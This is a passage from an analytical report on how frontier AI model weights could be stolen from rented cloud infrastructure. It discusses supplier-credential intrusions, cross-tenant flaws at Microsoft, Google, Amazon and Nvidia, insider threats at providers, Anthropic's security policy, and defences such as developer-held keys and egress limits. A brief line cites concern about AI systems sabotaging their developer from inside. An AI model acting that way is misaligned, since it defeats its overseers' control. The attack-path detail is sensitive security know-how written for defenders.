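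| Logins with ConnectWise's credentials, Huntress's count | Almost 1,000 business accounts | Unauthorised entry confirmed in 162 |

Microsoft saw no sign that guessing passwords had worked, but the group used a supplier's stolen credentials to enter scores of tenants. In some organisations it gained privileged access less than three hours after its first attempt. Microsoft also found changes to the credentials of other applications, which would let the group return after the victim had removed the ConnectWise application. ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, warned that closing the original route did not undo such changes (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*). The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

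Microsoft said that the attack did not stem from a compromise or flaw in its own systems. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but ConnectWise agrees that the credentials were its own. However, Microsoft designs the system that lets one application hold lasting rights in thousands of tenants, and Midnight Blizzard had already exploited the same kind of weakness against Microsoft when it took over the old test application. Both intrusions avoided the protections on human logins, because an application cannot approve a login prompt on a phone.

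A backup application for email and documents does not normally have access to storage that holds weights. The danger is in what the group did next, because a top-level administrator in a Microsoft tenant can grant themselves control of the organisation's Azure resources, including storage. An intruder who rose from a backup application to that role could therefore copy weights as well as read mail, if the developer kept both under one tenant. The targeted industries included technology and semiconductors, but the public accounts do not name an AI developer among the victims.

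Other groups have used this method. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese Silk Typhoon hackers are targeting cloud and IT apps*, Microsoft reported in 2025 that the Chinese group Silk Typhoon had stolen keys from companies that manage cloud services and used them to enter the systems of those companies' customers. The use of the same approach by two Chinese groups in less than two years suggests that state hackers find suppliers an efficient way into many tenants at once.

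### Why a developer that rents machines faces the same risk

A developer that rents cloud machines has a tenant much like those of Capital One and the victim of Storm-2949. Its administrators can approve a false prompt, its machines have identities that give access to storage, and its staff may have connected outside applications to it. The provider's identity system can work as designed and still release the weights to a thief, because it checks whether a request carries valid credentials and cannot detect that they were stolen.

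In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described another series of such intrusions, under way since May, in which attackers tricked employees, added their own login methods and downloaded files in bulk. Phishing-resistant login methods would probably have stopped much of this and made Storm-2949's first step harder, but they would not have stopped Storm-0940 from using ConnectWise's credentials.

Hosting the model on a managed service such as Bedrock removes some of this exposure, because a thief with the developer's logins could not enter the accounts that Amazon runs. But the developer still needs its own copies for training and research, including copies of unreleased models, and it keeps these in tenants where it sets the permissions.

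Moving to a provider with a better record does not remove the risk. A developer that uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft has to guard administrator accounts at all three. If its staff reach all three through one login system, an attacker has a single place to start, and a tricked administrator could expose the weights even at the provider with the best record.

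## Flaws in the separation between cloud customers

An attacker usually needs a stolen password, a tricked employee or a careless supplier to break into a customer's cloud tenant. If the provider's separation between tenants is flawed, an attacker can instead open an ordinary paid account and use it to reach other customers' data, even if those customers have made no mistakes. Researchers have found such flaws at all three hyperscalers and in software that most clouds use. No published account of these flaws describes stolen model weights, but some of the flaws could have brought an attacker close to the weights.

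### How providers keep customers apart

A virtual machine looks like a whole computer to the customer who rents it. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and the processor helps keep their memory separate. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and containers on one machine share the core of a single operating system. Containers start faster than virtual machines, but they give an attacker much more shared code to probe.

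In a managed service, such as a hosted database, customers share the running program too. One set of machines answers requests from thousands of customers, and the service's code has to return the right data to each. The service often holds keys or permissions that cover many customers, so one flaw can expose all of them.

The provider also checks the identity behind every request, and the security of stored weights depends mostly on that check. If anyone else uses the machine that loads the weights into its chips' memory, the security of the loaded weights also depends on the hypervisor or container.

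Outsiders, among them the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, found all six flaws in the table.

| Where the flaw was | Finder | Possible reach | Repair | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Cosmos DB ("ChaosDB") | Wiz, August 2021 | Other customers' databases | Two days after the report | Microsoft found none |
| Entra ID | Mollema, July 2025 | Almost any Microsoft tenant | Three days | Microsoft detected none |
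| Azure Cosmos DB ("CosmosEscape") | Wiz, November 2025 | Every database on the service | Entry point blocked in two days; full repair in about eight months | Microsoft found none |
| Google Looker Studio | Tenable, June 2025 | Databases connected to other customers' reports | Before publication in March 2026 | No evidence of any |
| Amazon's Firecracker | Anthropic; published April 2026 | The host machine, under extra conditions | New versions of the software | None publicly reported |
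| Nvidia Container Toolkit | Wiz, May 2025 | Other customers on the same machine | Fix published after 59 days | None publicly reported |

### A missing tenant check in Entra ID

The Entra ID flaw probably had the widest reach. Microsoft's services use special tokens to act on a user's behalf when they communicate with each other. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explained that an older interface for managing tenants accepted these tokens without checking which tenant they came from. Mollema could use a token from his own test tenant to act as any user in another tenant, including its top-level administrator. Storm-0558 had exploited a similar missing check in Microsoft's mail systems.

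Mollema thought the attack could have reached every tenant except, probably, those in Microsoft's separate national clouds. In any tenant it reached, the attacker could have used the administrator's powers to take control of the organisation's Azure resources, including any storage that held model weights. The attacker could also have entered other companies' services that the developer's staff signed in to with their Microsoft accounts. No security setting available to customers would have blocked the tokens.

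Microsoft's own tenant was exposed too, and Mollema expected it to be among the first an attacker could have taken over. Microsoft has licensed rights to OpenAI's models, so it may hold its own copies, but the public record doesn't show whether an administrator of that tenant could access them.

Customers had no log that would have shown an intruder reading their directory of users and settings. Changes usually left a record, but they appeared to come from a genuine administrator. A thief would normally have had to change permissions before copying model weights, so Microsoft's statement that it detected no abuse is more reassuring about stolen weights than about stolen directory data. Mollema published a search that customers could run on their own logs to find these changes, which mixed an administrator's name with that of a Microsoft service.

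### Keys to other customers' databases

In 2021 a flaw gave any Azure user full control of other customers' databases in Cosmos DB, one of Azure's main database services. Wiz's *ChaosDB* reported that the flaw affected thousands of organisations. Microsoft (2021) said that it affected only a subset of customers and that neither outsiders nor Wiz's researchers had accessed customer data.

Fixing the flaw did not remove the risk, because an attacker might already have copied customers' long-lived database keys. According to IT Pro's *Microsoft Azure flaw exposed 'thousands' of customer databases*, Microsoft apparently could not change those keys itself, and it told customers whose keys the research might have exposed to replace them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2021) encouraged users more generally to consider replacing their keys, since the researchers suggested that the exposure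 might have begun before the fix.

Four years later, Wiz found another way into the same service. *CosmosEscape* describes how Wiz's researchers got past the restrictions on database queries and ran their own code on machines that handle many customers' requests. From there they reached a single signing key that an attacker could have used to get full access to any Cosmos DB account in any region. The key also gave access to a directory of accounts, which would have let an attacker find a particular company's databases. Databases closed to the public internet were exposed too, because the compromised machines enforced that restriction.

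Cosmos DB limits each record to about 2 megabytes, too little for a frontier model's weights, so any danger to them would have been indirect. For example, a developer might have stored an access key in a Cosmos DB database. Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, and its Copilot assistant also keep data in Cosmos DB, and Wiz said those databases were potentially accessible. Wiz did not show what an attacker could have done by altering Entra ID's records, so it remains unclear how this might have exposed weights.

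Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours but took until July 2026 to finish replacing the design and remove the key. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) treats this delay as more important than the flaw itself and notes how little customers could do in the meantime. Blocking the entry point alone would not have disabled any copy of the key made before November 2025. Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found only the researchers' activity.

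### Google services that could be misused to read data

Some cloud services read data using their own broad permissions or those of the customer who set them up. An outsider who tricks such a service into acting for them benefits from its permissions. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem.

The Hacker News (2026) reported nine flaws in Looker Studio, Google's tool for turning company data into charts and reports. An attacker could have queried victims' databases and extracted or changed data, in some cases without the victim doing anything, though those databases would rarely hold model weights.

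A flaw in Apigee, a Google Cloud service that companies use to manage their APIs, came closer to exposing model weights. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy*, an attacker could make Apigee's internal analytics system read other tenants' files in Google Cloud Storage. Developers store weights in storage services like this one. But an attacker could presumably read only files that Apigee's accounts had permission to open, and a developer has no obvious reason to give Apigee access to its weights.

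Tenable also found a flaw in Google's monitoring service that could leak another tenant's data if someone in that tenant opened a dashboard prepared by the attacker (*Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring Cross-Tenant BigQuery Leak with Custom Dashboard*). Tenable labelled this flaw "High" and the Apigee flaw "Medium", though it called the Apigee flaw "critical" in the text of the same advisory. Severity is partly a matter of judgement, which matters when a provider promises to publish only critical flaws.

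### Flaws in software that divides up machines

Amazon's open-source Firecracker software creates small virtual machines for services that run many customers' programs side by side. Amazon Web Services' *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed in April that someone with full control of one of these virtual machines might be able to run code on the physical machine underneath. The attack needed further conditions to work, and a flaw in Firecracker doesn't prove that any of Amazon's live services was vulnerable. Amazon rents out machines with AI chips through a different system, Nitro, so the flaw probably had little effect on the security of models in use.

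GCVE's public database entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-5747*, credits Anthropic with finding it. A developer can at least inspect the parts of a provider's systems that the provider has open-sourced.

An older, more serious flaw affected Glue, Amazon's service for preparing data. The security company Orca disclosed in January 2022 that an attacker could have used the access other customers had granted to Glue, which often includes access to storage. Amazon said it had checked its logs back to the service's launch and found activity only between the researchers' own accounts.

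The flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit could have exposed model weights in use. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reported that a malicious container could take full control of its host machine and steal or alter the data and models of everyone else using it. The Hacker News (2025) listed its severity as 9.0 out of 10. Wiz had already disclosed a similar flaw in the toolkit in 2024.

A frontier model usually fills whole machines, so its developer often doesn't share them with other customers. The flaw was more dangerous on services where many small customers share chips. It could still have affected a developer that ran a malicious container from an outside source on its own machines. Wiz concluded that containers are not a strong security barrier and that providers should add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

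Operators also had to install Nvidia's fix themselves, so some machines will have stayed exposed for longer than the 59 days in the table, which run from Wiz's report to Nvidia's public notice.

### Which flaws become public

The main public catalogue of software flaws gives each one a number, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The catalogue developed around software that people install, and they use its entries to learn what to update. When a cloud provider fixes a flaw in its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so providers long saw little reason to create an entry. They could fix a flaw that had exposed thousands of customers without telling any of them.

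The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted every cloud flaw to have a CVE so that customers could judge how well each provider handles security, but in 2024 Microsoft and Google promised them only for critical flaws. In her March 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, Brackett argued that letting providers choose what to disclose distorts the public data. A flaw without a CVE cannot appear on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which held 1,551 entries at the time. If attackers exploited such a flaw, the government could not use the list, one of its main ways of warning people.

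Brackett named no similar promise from Amazon. Amazon does publish some flaws that it has fixed itself. AWS (2026) described one in a Bedrock service for AI agents, even though customers didn't need to do anything. But occasional notices don't show how many flaws Amazon leaves unpublished.

The Entra ID flaw shows how Microsoft's promise works in practice. Microsoft issued a CVE, which was published seven weeks after the fix. The record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and marks it as one in a hosted service. The Stack (2025) called Microsoft's notice "bare-bones", and SecurityWeek complained that telling customers they need take no action disguised a far greater threat. Mollema explained the flaw's full reach 13 days after the CVE was published. Without his account, a developer would have known that the identity system had a serious flaw,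 but not that outsiders could have accessed its own tenant.

The public explanation of CosmosEscape came more than eight months after Microsoft blocked the entry point. Microsoft had a good reason to wait, because describing the key while it still existed would have helped attackers. But during those months, developers with data in Azure made decisions without knowing about the problem.

The least visible flaws are probably those that a provider's own staff find. An outside researcher usually wants to publish, and Mollema and Wiz both had conference talks to give. An employee who finds an equally bad flaw reports it internally, and outsiders may never hear of it unless the provider rates it critical. Wiz backs a public database of known cloud flaws, but Brackett pointed out that such projects cannot compel providers to take part. She recommended that the White House's cyber office lead a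 government-backed system for sharing data on both critical and less serious flaws.

### How much a published flaw counts against a provider

Every flaw in the table was real and had been open for an unknown time before a friendly researcher found it. Suppose that in any given month a hostile state is a quarter as likely as friendly researchers to find a given flaw. The chance that the state finds it first is then one in five (0.25 ÷ 1.25). Over three such flaws, if the searches are independent, the chance that the state finds at least one first is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. These figures are invented, and log reviews that find no misuse should lower the estimate. Even so, the researcher who reported a flaw may not have been the first to find it.

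Small groups also had the skill to find these flaws. Mollema found the Entra ID flaw while preparing for conferences, and six people signed Wiz's account of CosmosEscape. These researchers are specialists with years of practice, so most criminals could not have matched them, but a state's hacking service could employ many people who are as skilled.

The same record can also be read more favourably. Researchers examined Microsoft's services closely and reported what they found, and Microsoft blocked three very serious flaws within three days each. It also replaced the design behind CosmosEscape, a more lasting repair than closing one entry point. A provider that invites and pays for outside scrutiny will have a longer list of published flaws than an equally weak provider that nobody examines. Brackett reported that Google's cloud reward programme had paid about $3.6 million over the previous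 year, so Google's services get considerable attention too.

Repeated flaws of the same kind are stronger evidence against a provider than a single flaw, because they suggest that it repaired one instance without looking for others. Microsoft's record is the worst in this respect. Wiz found ways to take over other customers' Cosmos DB databases in 2021 and again in 2025. In 2023, Microsoft's mail systems failed to check whether a key was valid for a business customer, and two years later an interface to its identity system, Entra ID, failed to check which tenant a token came from. Practical 365 noted that the Entra ID flaw had gone undetected throughout Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, which was 20 months old by then.

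Other companies have also had repeated flaws. Nvidia's toolkit had two similar ones in about a year, and Tenable found several Google services that an outsider could use to reach another customer's data. Similar software can also be flawed at more than one provider. CosmosEscape began in Microsoft's support for Gremlin, a language for querying networks of linked records. On 15 October 2026, 11 weeks after Wiz published its findings, the GCVE database recorded a flaw in the Gremlin import feature of Neptune, an Amazon database. The flaw might let a logged-in user run code and obtain internal service credentials. It is unclear from the record whether those credentials could have given access to other customers' data.

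Comparisons between providers also depend on who is searching for flaws and with what tools. Google now owns Wiz, which found both Cosmos DB flaws. Microsoft confirmed both, and the first predates the purchase, so Google's ownership doesn't cast doubt on them, but it may influence whose services Wiz examines next. An AI system that Wiz is developing to find flaws also helped with CosmosEscape. As such tools improve, researchers will probably publish more flaws at every provider, even where security is getting better.

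## Whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders

Outsiders carried out the intrusions at Microsoft, Google and Amazon described so far. A provider's own staff already have badges, logins and knowledge of the systems. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will misuse that access, by choice or under pressure, or that someone else will take over their account. The US agency CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, so suppliers and repair staff can count as insiders.

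Storing model weights on rented machines involves both the AI developer and the cloud provider. An Amazon engineer is an insider at Amazon, but it is less clear whether they are also an insider at Anthropic, whose weights Amazon hosts. The answer mattered in November 2025 because Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate spies but much weaker protection against some insiders.

### Four kinds of threat from inside a provider

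| Who | What they can already do | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| A technician with physical access | Open racks, remove parts, attach devices | Encrypted disks, cameras, not knowing which machines hold the weights |
| An administrator with remote access | Change software or permissions on many machines | Approval rules, logs, limits on staff logins |
| An employee acting for a state | Whatever the job allows, with a state's tools and patience behind it | Vetting and monitoring, plus the same technical controls |
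| The company's leadership | Order staff to do any of this, and change the logs | The law, the risk of discovery, staff who refuse or report it |

A technician acting alone is probably the least dangerous of these people. One stolen disk holds encrypted data, and a frontier model in use is spread over many chips, so the technician would need a lot of skill and luck to steal the weights. An administrator can work remotely and reach more machines, but usually leaves a record.

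Outsiders often gain an administrator's or engineer's access too, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft in 2021. A state can get the same access by recruiting an employee. RAND deals with insiders at SL3 and with state operations at SL4 and SL5, so a recruited employee has the access of an SL3 insider and the far greater resources of a state.

The risk of getting caught is the main restraint on leadership, because the company itself runs the cameras, logs and approval rules that restrain everyone else.

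### What the ASL-3 standard covered

The ASL-3 Security Standard is Anthropic's set of protections for the weights of certain models, first applied in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the standard from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and divided attackers into two groups.

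- In scope: activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's internal employees, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods.
- Out of scope: states that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising insiders, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop attacks on previously unknown flaws.

A footnote to "internal employees" then limited the promise to basic insiders, defined as employees with no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights. Employees who had such access or could request it were classed as sophisticated insiders, regardless of their skill, and were out of scope.

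Anthropic had added this exclusion by changing the footnote on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The main danger at this level of capability was that people with basic scientific training might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought this required large numbers of people to have a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. In its view, the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. For its threshold on AI research, Anthropic was more worried about AI systems sabotaging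 the company from inside than about stolen weights.

This reasoning fits a thief who keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but it is weaker for one who publishes them, because anyone with enough chips could then run the model without safeguards. The exclusion also weakened the promise about criminals, who often get in by hijacking an employee's account. If a criminal group took over the account of someone with access to the weights, it is unclear whether this counted under the standard as an attack by criminals or by an insider.

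Elsewhere in the May 2025 report, Anthropic listed attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the routes it had considered. It also required third-party partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including role-based access, audit logs, approval of access for model deployments and protections against insider threats. The standard therefore covered a criminal gang that broke into Amazon to steal Claude, however "insider" was defined, but it was less clear whether it covered Amazon's own staff.

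### The accusation and Anthropic's replies

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams had to cover any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He believed an executive at one of these companies could have the weights taken from its own machines, which would put Anthropic in breach of its policy. He objected that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, though he did not think its choice of these hosts was especially reckless and wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world.

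Habryka thought the hyperscalers did not fall under the exception for about ten highly capable non-state groups, partly because an executive's order would make a novel attack unnecessary. But the exception depended on a group's capabilities, whatever method it used. Google's researchers regularly find unknown flaws in other companies' software, so Google could plausibly be one of the ten. Habryka also argued that if Amazon and Google counted, so would many other organisations, bringing the total well above ten. This argument is harder to judge because Anthropic did not publish a list.

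Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections applied to cloud deployments without exception. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied in a brief email that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the threat was outside the policy's scope because of the same change. He added that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic could require the same controls at every host without claiming that they would stop a host's own leadership. A reader who saw only Clinton's public comment might have thought Clinton was claiming more.

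### Thousands of people or fewer than a hundred

Karnofsky's reply worked only if "insider" included people at other companies. He thought it did, citing CISA's definition. He considered people with authorised access a natural category wherever they work, because they are all hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vet its members.

Habryka asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and concluded that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He was 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. Another commenter searched RAND's report and found that its discussions of insider threats almost always mentioned only employees, although one phrase seemed to allow for other people.

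The policy's text mostly favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and explained the change by referring to the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. The report's requirement that partners protect against insider threats shows that partners have insiders too, but these could be the partners' own insiders rather than Anthropic's. CISA's definition supports Karnofsky on how the security field uses the word "insider", but it does not show how Anthropic used it in this policy.

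Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. If each person had a one in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year (an invented rate), independently of the others, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 0.7% for a group of 75 and about 22% for a group of 2,500. Many attempts would fail, but a developer that excludes thousands of people leaves out much more risk than one that excludes only its own most trusted staff.

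Karnofsky disputed the estimate. He thought that the definition would cover more people inside Anthropic than outside it, and that thousands of people at partner companies did not have authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which data-centre executives clearly have, and not to authorised access to the weights themselves.

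Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he was unsure why the policy was worded differently. On his reading, a data-centre manager who is not authorised to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the May 2025 exclusion does not apply to them. Habryka concluded that his original accusation stood.

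In a later comment, Karnofsky confirmed that he regarded partners' employees as in scope if they had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. He stressed that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

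The table shows how the three meanings of "insider" affect the promise, assuming that anyone stealing for a company counts as part of a corporate espionage team and that none of the hyperscalers is among the ten excluded groups.

| Person at the provider | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders | Anyone with access to the machines is an insider | Anyone with authorised access to the weights is an insider |
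|---|---|---|---|
| Technician who may not open the weights | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| Administrator who may handle the weights | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Employee recruited by a state to target Anthropic | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Executive who orders a theft | In scope | Out of scope | In scope, unless the executive has authorised access |

The meaning that Karnofsky settled on depends on who authorises access. When a provider sells a model as a managed service, it sets the permissions on the stored weights, so its leadership could give a team permission and then have that team copy the weights. Unless the contract gives the developer a say in who gets access, the provider decides which of its staff are out of scope. Habryka asked whether Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had authorised access to Claude, but Karnofsky did not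 discuss individual cases.

By the end of the exchange, Habryka and Karnofsky agreed that at least some provider staff were in scope but disagreed about whether those people could get the weights out. Habryka pointed to an Anthropic paper that described protections against physical access to a machine, most of which were not standard practice in data centres. Karnofsky's contrary impression rested on vetting that Anthropic has not published, so outsiders could not settle the question.

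### How likely a theft by leadership is

Karnofsky doubted that the hyperscalers had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He also thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable than it was in 2025. Habryka guessed there was a 6% chance that one of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which a large company risked enormous penalties for what he considered a smaller gain.

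The year Habryka had in mind ended in November 2026, and no such attempt has become public, but this is only weak evidence that none took place. If an attempt had a 50% chance of becoming public within the year, the lack of reports would lower his 6% to about 3%. If the chance was only 20%, it would lower it to just under 5%. The second figure seems more reasonable, because an executive who controls the logs would probably be harder to catch than an ordinary employee.

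### What the policy has said since February 2026

To fix the policy, Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major computing providers, use a different word from "insider", or at least define the word clearly, in that order of preference. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, he then led the work on that version, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

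The rewrite adopted none of the three repairs and removed the security standard's list of attackers, along with the footnote. Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, neither defines "insider" nor mentions the staff of cloud providers. The changelogs for these revisions list changes to capability thresholds, risk reports and outside review.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic undertakes to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3 and to publish updates in its regular risk reports. The policy's standards for developers in general have changed more. At the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, a developer should be able to argue that individuals and relatively small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. It should also take precautions against opportunistic theft. The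 test now depends on the harm a theft would cause. It would probably not cover a cloud company that took Claude's weights to improve its own products, although such a company would plainly have counted as a corporate spy under the 2025 list.

The word "insider" still appears in the part about AI that could automate research. There Anthropic recommends controls on employees and contractors up to and including the chief executive, and plans to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4, but says organisations bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic both joined such a regime, Anthropic could stop planning for a theft ordered by Google's leadership, even though Google would have the same physical control of its machines.

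Two of the policy's oversight rules are relevant to whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders, but neither settles the question. The officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's procedures, but does not assess the results.

In December 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that Anthropic had set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal. These environments could reduce the number of cloud provider staff who can access the weights, but only if the restrictions apply to the provider's employees as well as Anthropic's.

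### What providers' staff are known to have done

No public case involves a cloud provider's employee taking a customer's model weights, but there is better evidence that staff at these companies sometimes abuse their access. In 2010 Google confirmed that it had dismissed an engineer for breaking its privacy rules, after reports that he had looked into the accounts of teenagers he knew. His job maintaining Google's systems gave him access to those accounts.

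The most relevant theft also took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, worked on the systems that run AI in Google's data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one machine for training models.

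According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. While still employed at Google, he founded an AI company in China. A colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China, so that he seemed to be working in the United States. Google began to investigate him in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, and found the earlier uploads only after it learned about his company.

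Ding was a Google employee who stole Google's own secrets, and the charges did not involve customer data. His method would also have been useless for stealing weights, because a few thousand pages amount to megabytes and a frontier model to terabytes, and an upload that large from a laptop would be much easier to spot. But the documents described the kind of machines on which Google runs its own and its customers' models, which could help someone plan an attack on those machines. The case also shows how long one of the industry's best-resourced security teams can overlook a patient employee who stays within his normal permissions. In convicting Ding of economic espionage, the jury found that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

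Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could hardly be secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but if the lawyers were right about the number, Google had given very wide access to material it considered highly valuable.

Microsoft's use of engineers in China raises a different problem, because nobody has shown that any of them did anything wrong. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that for about a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. US rules required people with access to sensitive data to be citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore had the engineers work through "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances who entered commands for them.

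Many escorts knew much less about the systems than the engineers they were supervising. One told ProPublica that the escorts could not really tell whether the engineers' work was malicious. An escort might therefore have entered a harmful command that an engineer had disguised as routine maintenance, and because it ran under the escort's login, the log would have recorded an approved action by a cleared American. The systems held sensitive but unclassified information, some of which directly supported military operations.

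Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud within days of ProPublica's report. The department sent the company a formal letter of concern, ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and later barred its cloud suppliers from using staff in China for such work. In December 2025 Congress put a similar ban into law. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had used engineers in China to support cloud services for other federal departments, including Justice and Treasury.

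Senior officials at the Defense Department, one of the most security-conscious customers in the world, do not appear to have understood the arrangement. ProPublica reported that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department mentioned escorted access but did not say that the engineers were in China. The citizenship rules that led Microsoft to use escorts would not protect an AI developer on its ordinary commercial cloud. Public reporting does not show which engineers, in which countries, can work on the machines that hold frontier models. A developer that wants to limit this access would need to negotiate the limits in its contract and find a way to check that the provider complied.

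## What a developer can protect without trusting its provider

A contract can limit which of a provider's staff work on a developer's machines, but the developer still has to trust the provider to keep to it. Technical measures can reduce the need for trust, but each one in the table protects the weights against only some failures at the provider.

| Measure | Provider failure it survives | Provider failure it does not survive |
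|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a key the developer holds | A thief copies stored files or disks | A thief reads the memory of a machine that is running the model |
| Limits on outgoing data | An intruder controls the machines but not the network | The intruder controls the network equipment too |
| Approval by two people | One employee is dishonest or falls for a trick | An intruder can grant permissions without asking anyone |
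| Dedicated machines | Another customer breaks out of their own environment | The provider's administrators, or someone using their accounts, attack the machine |
| Confidential computing | An administrator or intruder controls the machine remotely | The attacker can physically tamper with the machine, or finds a flaw in the chip |

### Keys the developer holds

Cloud providers normally encrypt stored files, but a provider that also runs the key service can decrypt them. A developer can take that ability away by running its own key server, the program that holds the key and decides which machines may use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on serving AI models securely, compares three places to put it. (Pattern Labs is a security company that now calls itself Irregular.)

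| Location of the key server | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account at the company hosting the model | Easy to set up | Anyone who takes over the account, or the provider, can change who may decrypt |
| The developer's own machines, or another cloud | The host's administrators cannot change the rules | The developer must build and defend the server and its connection to the host |
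| Inside the protected environment that runs the model | The key never leaves that environment | Hard to build, partly because some environments have no permanent storage |

Keeping the encryption key with the host gives weak protection against an intruder there. In the paper's example, a thief with an administrator's Amazon account finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, then edits one rule to give themselves access. Storm-2949 did something very similar when it changed the settings of its victim's Key Vault.

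A key server elsewhere would have stopped that step. With one in place, a thief with a forged token like those Storm-0558 used could download the encrypted file but not open it. This protection disappears if the key server accepts logins from the host's identity system.

However, a machine must decrypt a model to run it. Once the key server releases the key to a rented machine, anyone who can read that machine's memory can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers were too immature for models of this size.

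The developer still gains a record of every key release, and the provider cannot edit that record. The developer can also keep the key server offline until a machine needs to load the model. Keeping it offline works better for a risky model with few users than for a popular one, which new machines load all the time.

Encryption may only delay a thief who copies the encrypted weights and waits for the key to leak. Replacing the key does not protect a stolen copy, because the old key still decrypts it.

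### Limits on outgoing data

If outgoing data is limited to 1 megabyte a second, copying the 2-terabyte model described earlier would take about 23 days, and copying the version shrunk to half a terabyte would take about 6. Without a limit, the theft could take minutes.

The extra time helps only if someone notices the theft before it ends. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 about a month after the first known access, and Microsoft took six or seven weeks to notice Midnight Blizzard. At 1 megabyte a second, either group could have copied the 2-terabyte model before being noticed. Stretching the theft of even the half-terabyte version to ten weeks would require limiting all outgoing traffic combined to about 83 kilobytes a second.

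A limit of 83 kilobytes a second can still serve some customers because text is small. At roughly 4 bytes per token, it would carry about 20,000 tokens a second, before any overhead. A popular service needs far more, so the developer has to raise the limit or give each group of machines its own. A thief who can use 100 machines, each with a limit of 1 megabyte a second, can copy the 2-terabyte model in about five and a half hours.

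The limit also has to be out of the intruder's control, which is hard to ensure on the provider's own network. A limit on the internet connection may not slow copying to another customer's storage in the same cloud, and it doesn't stop a technician from carrying a disk out of the building.

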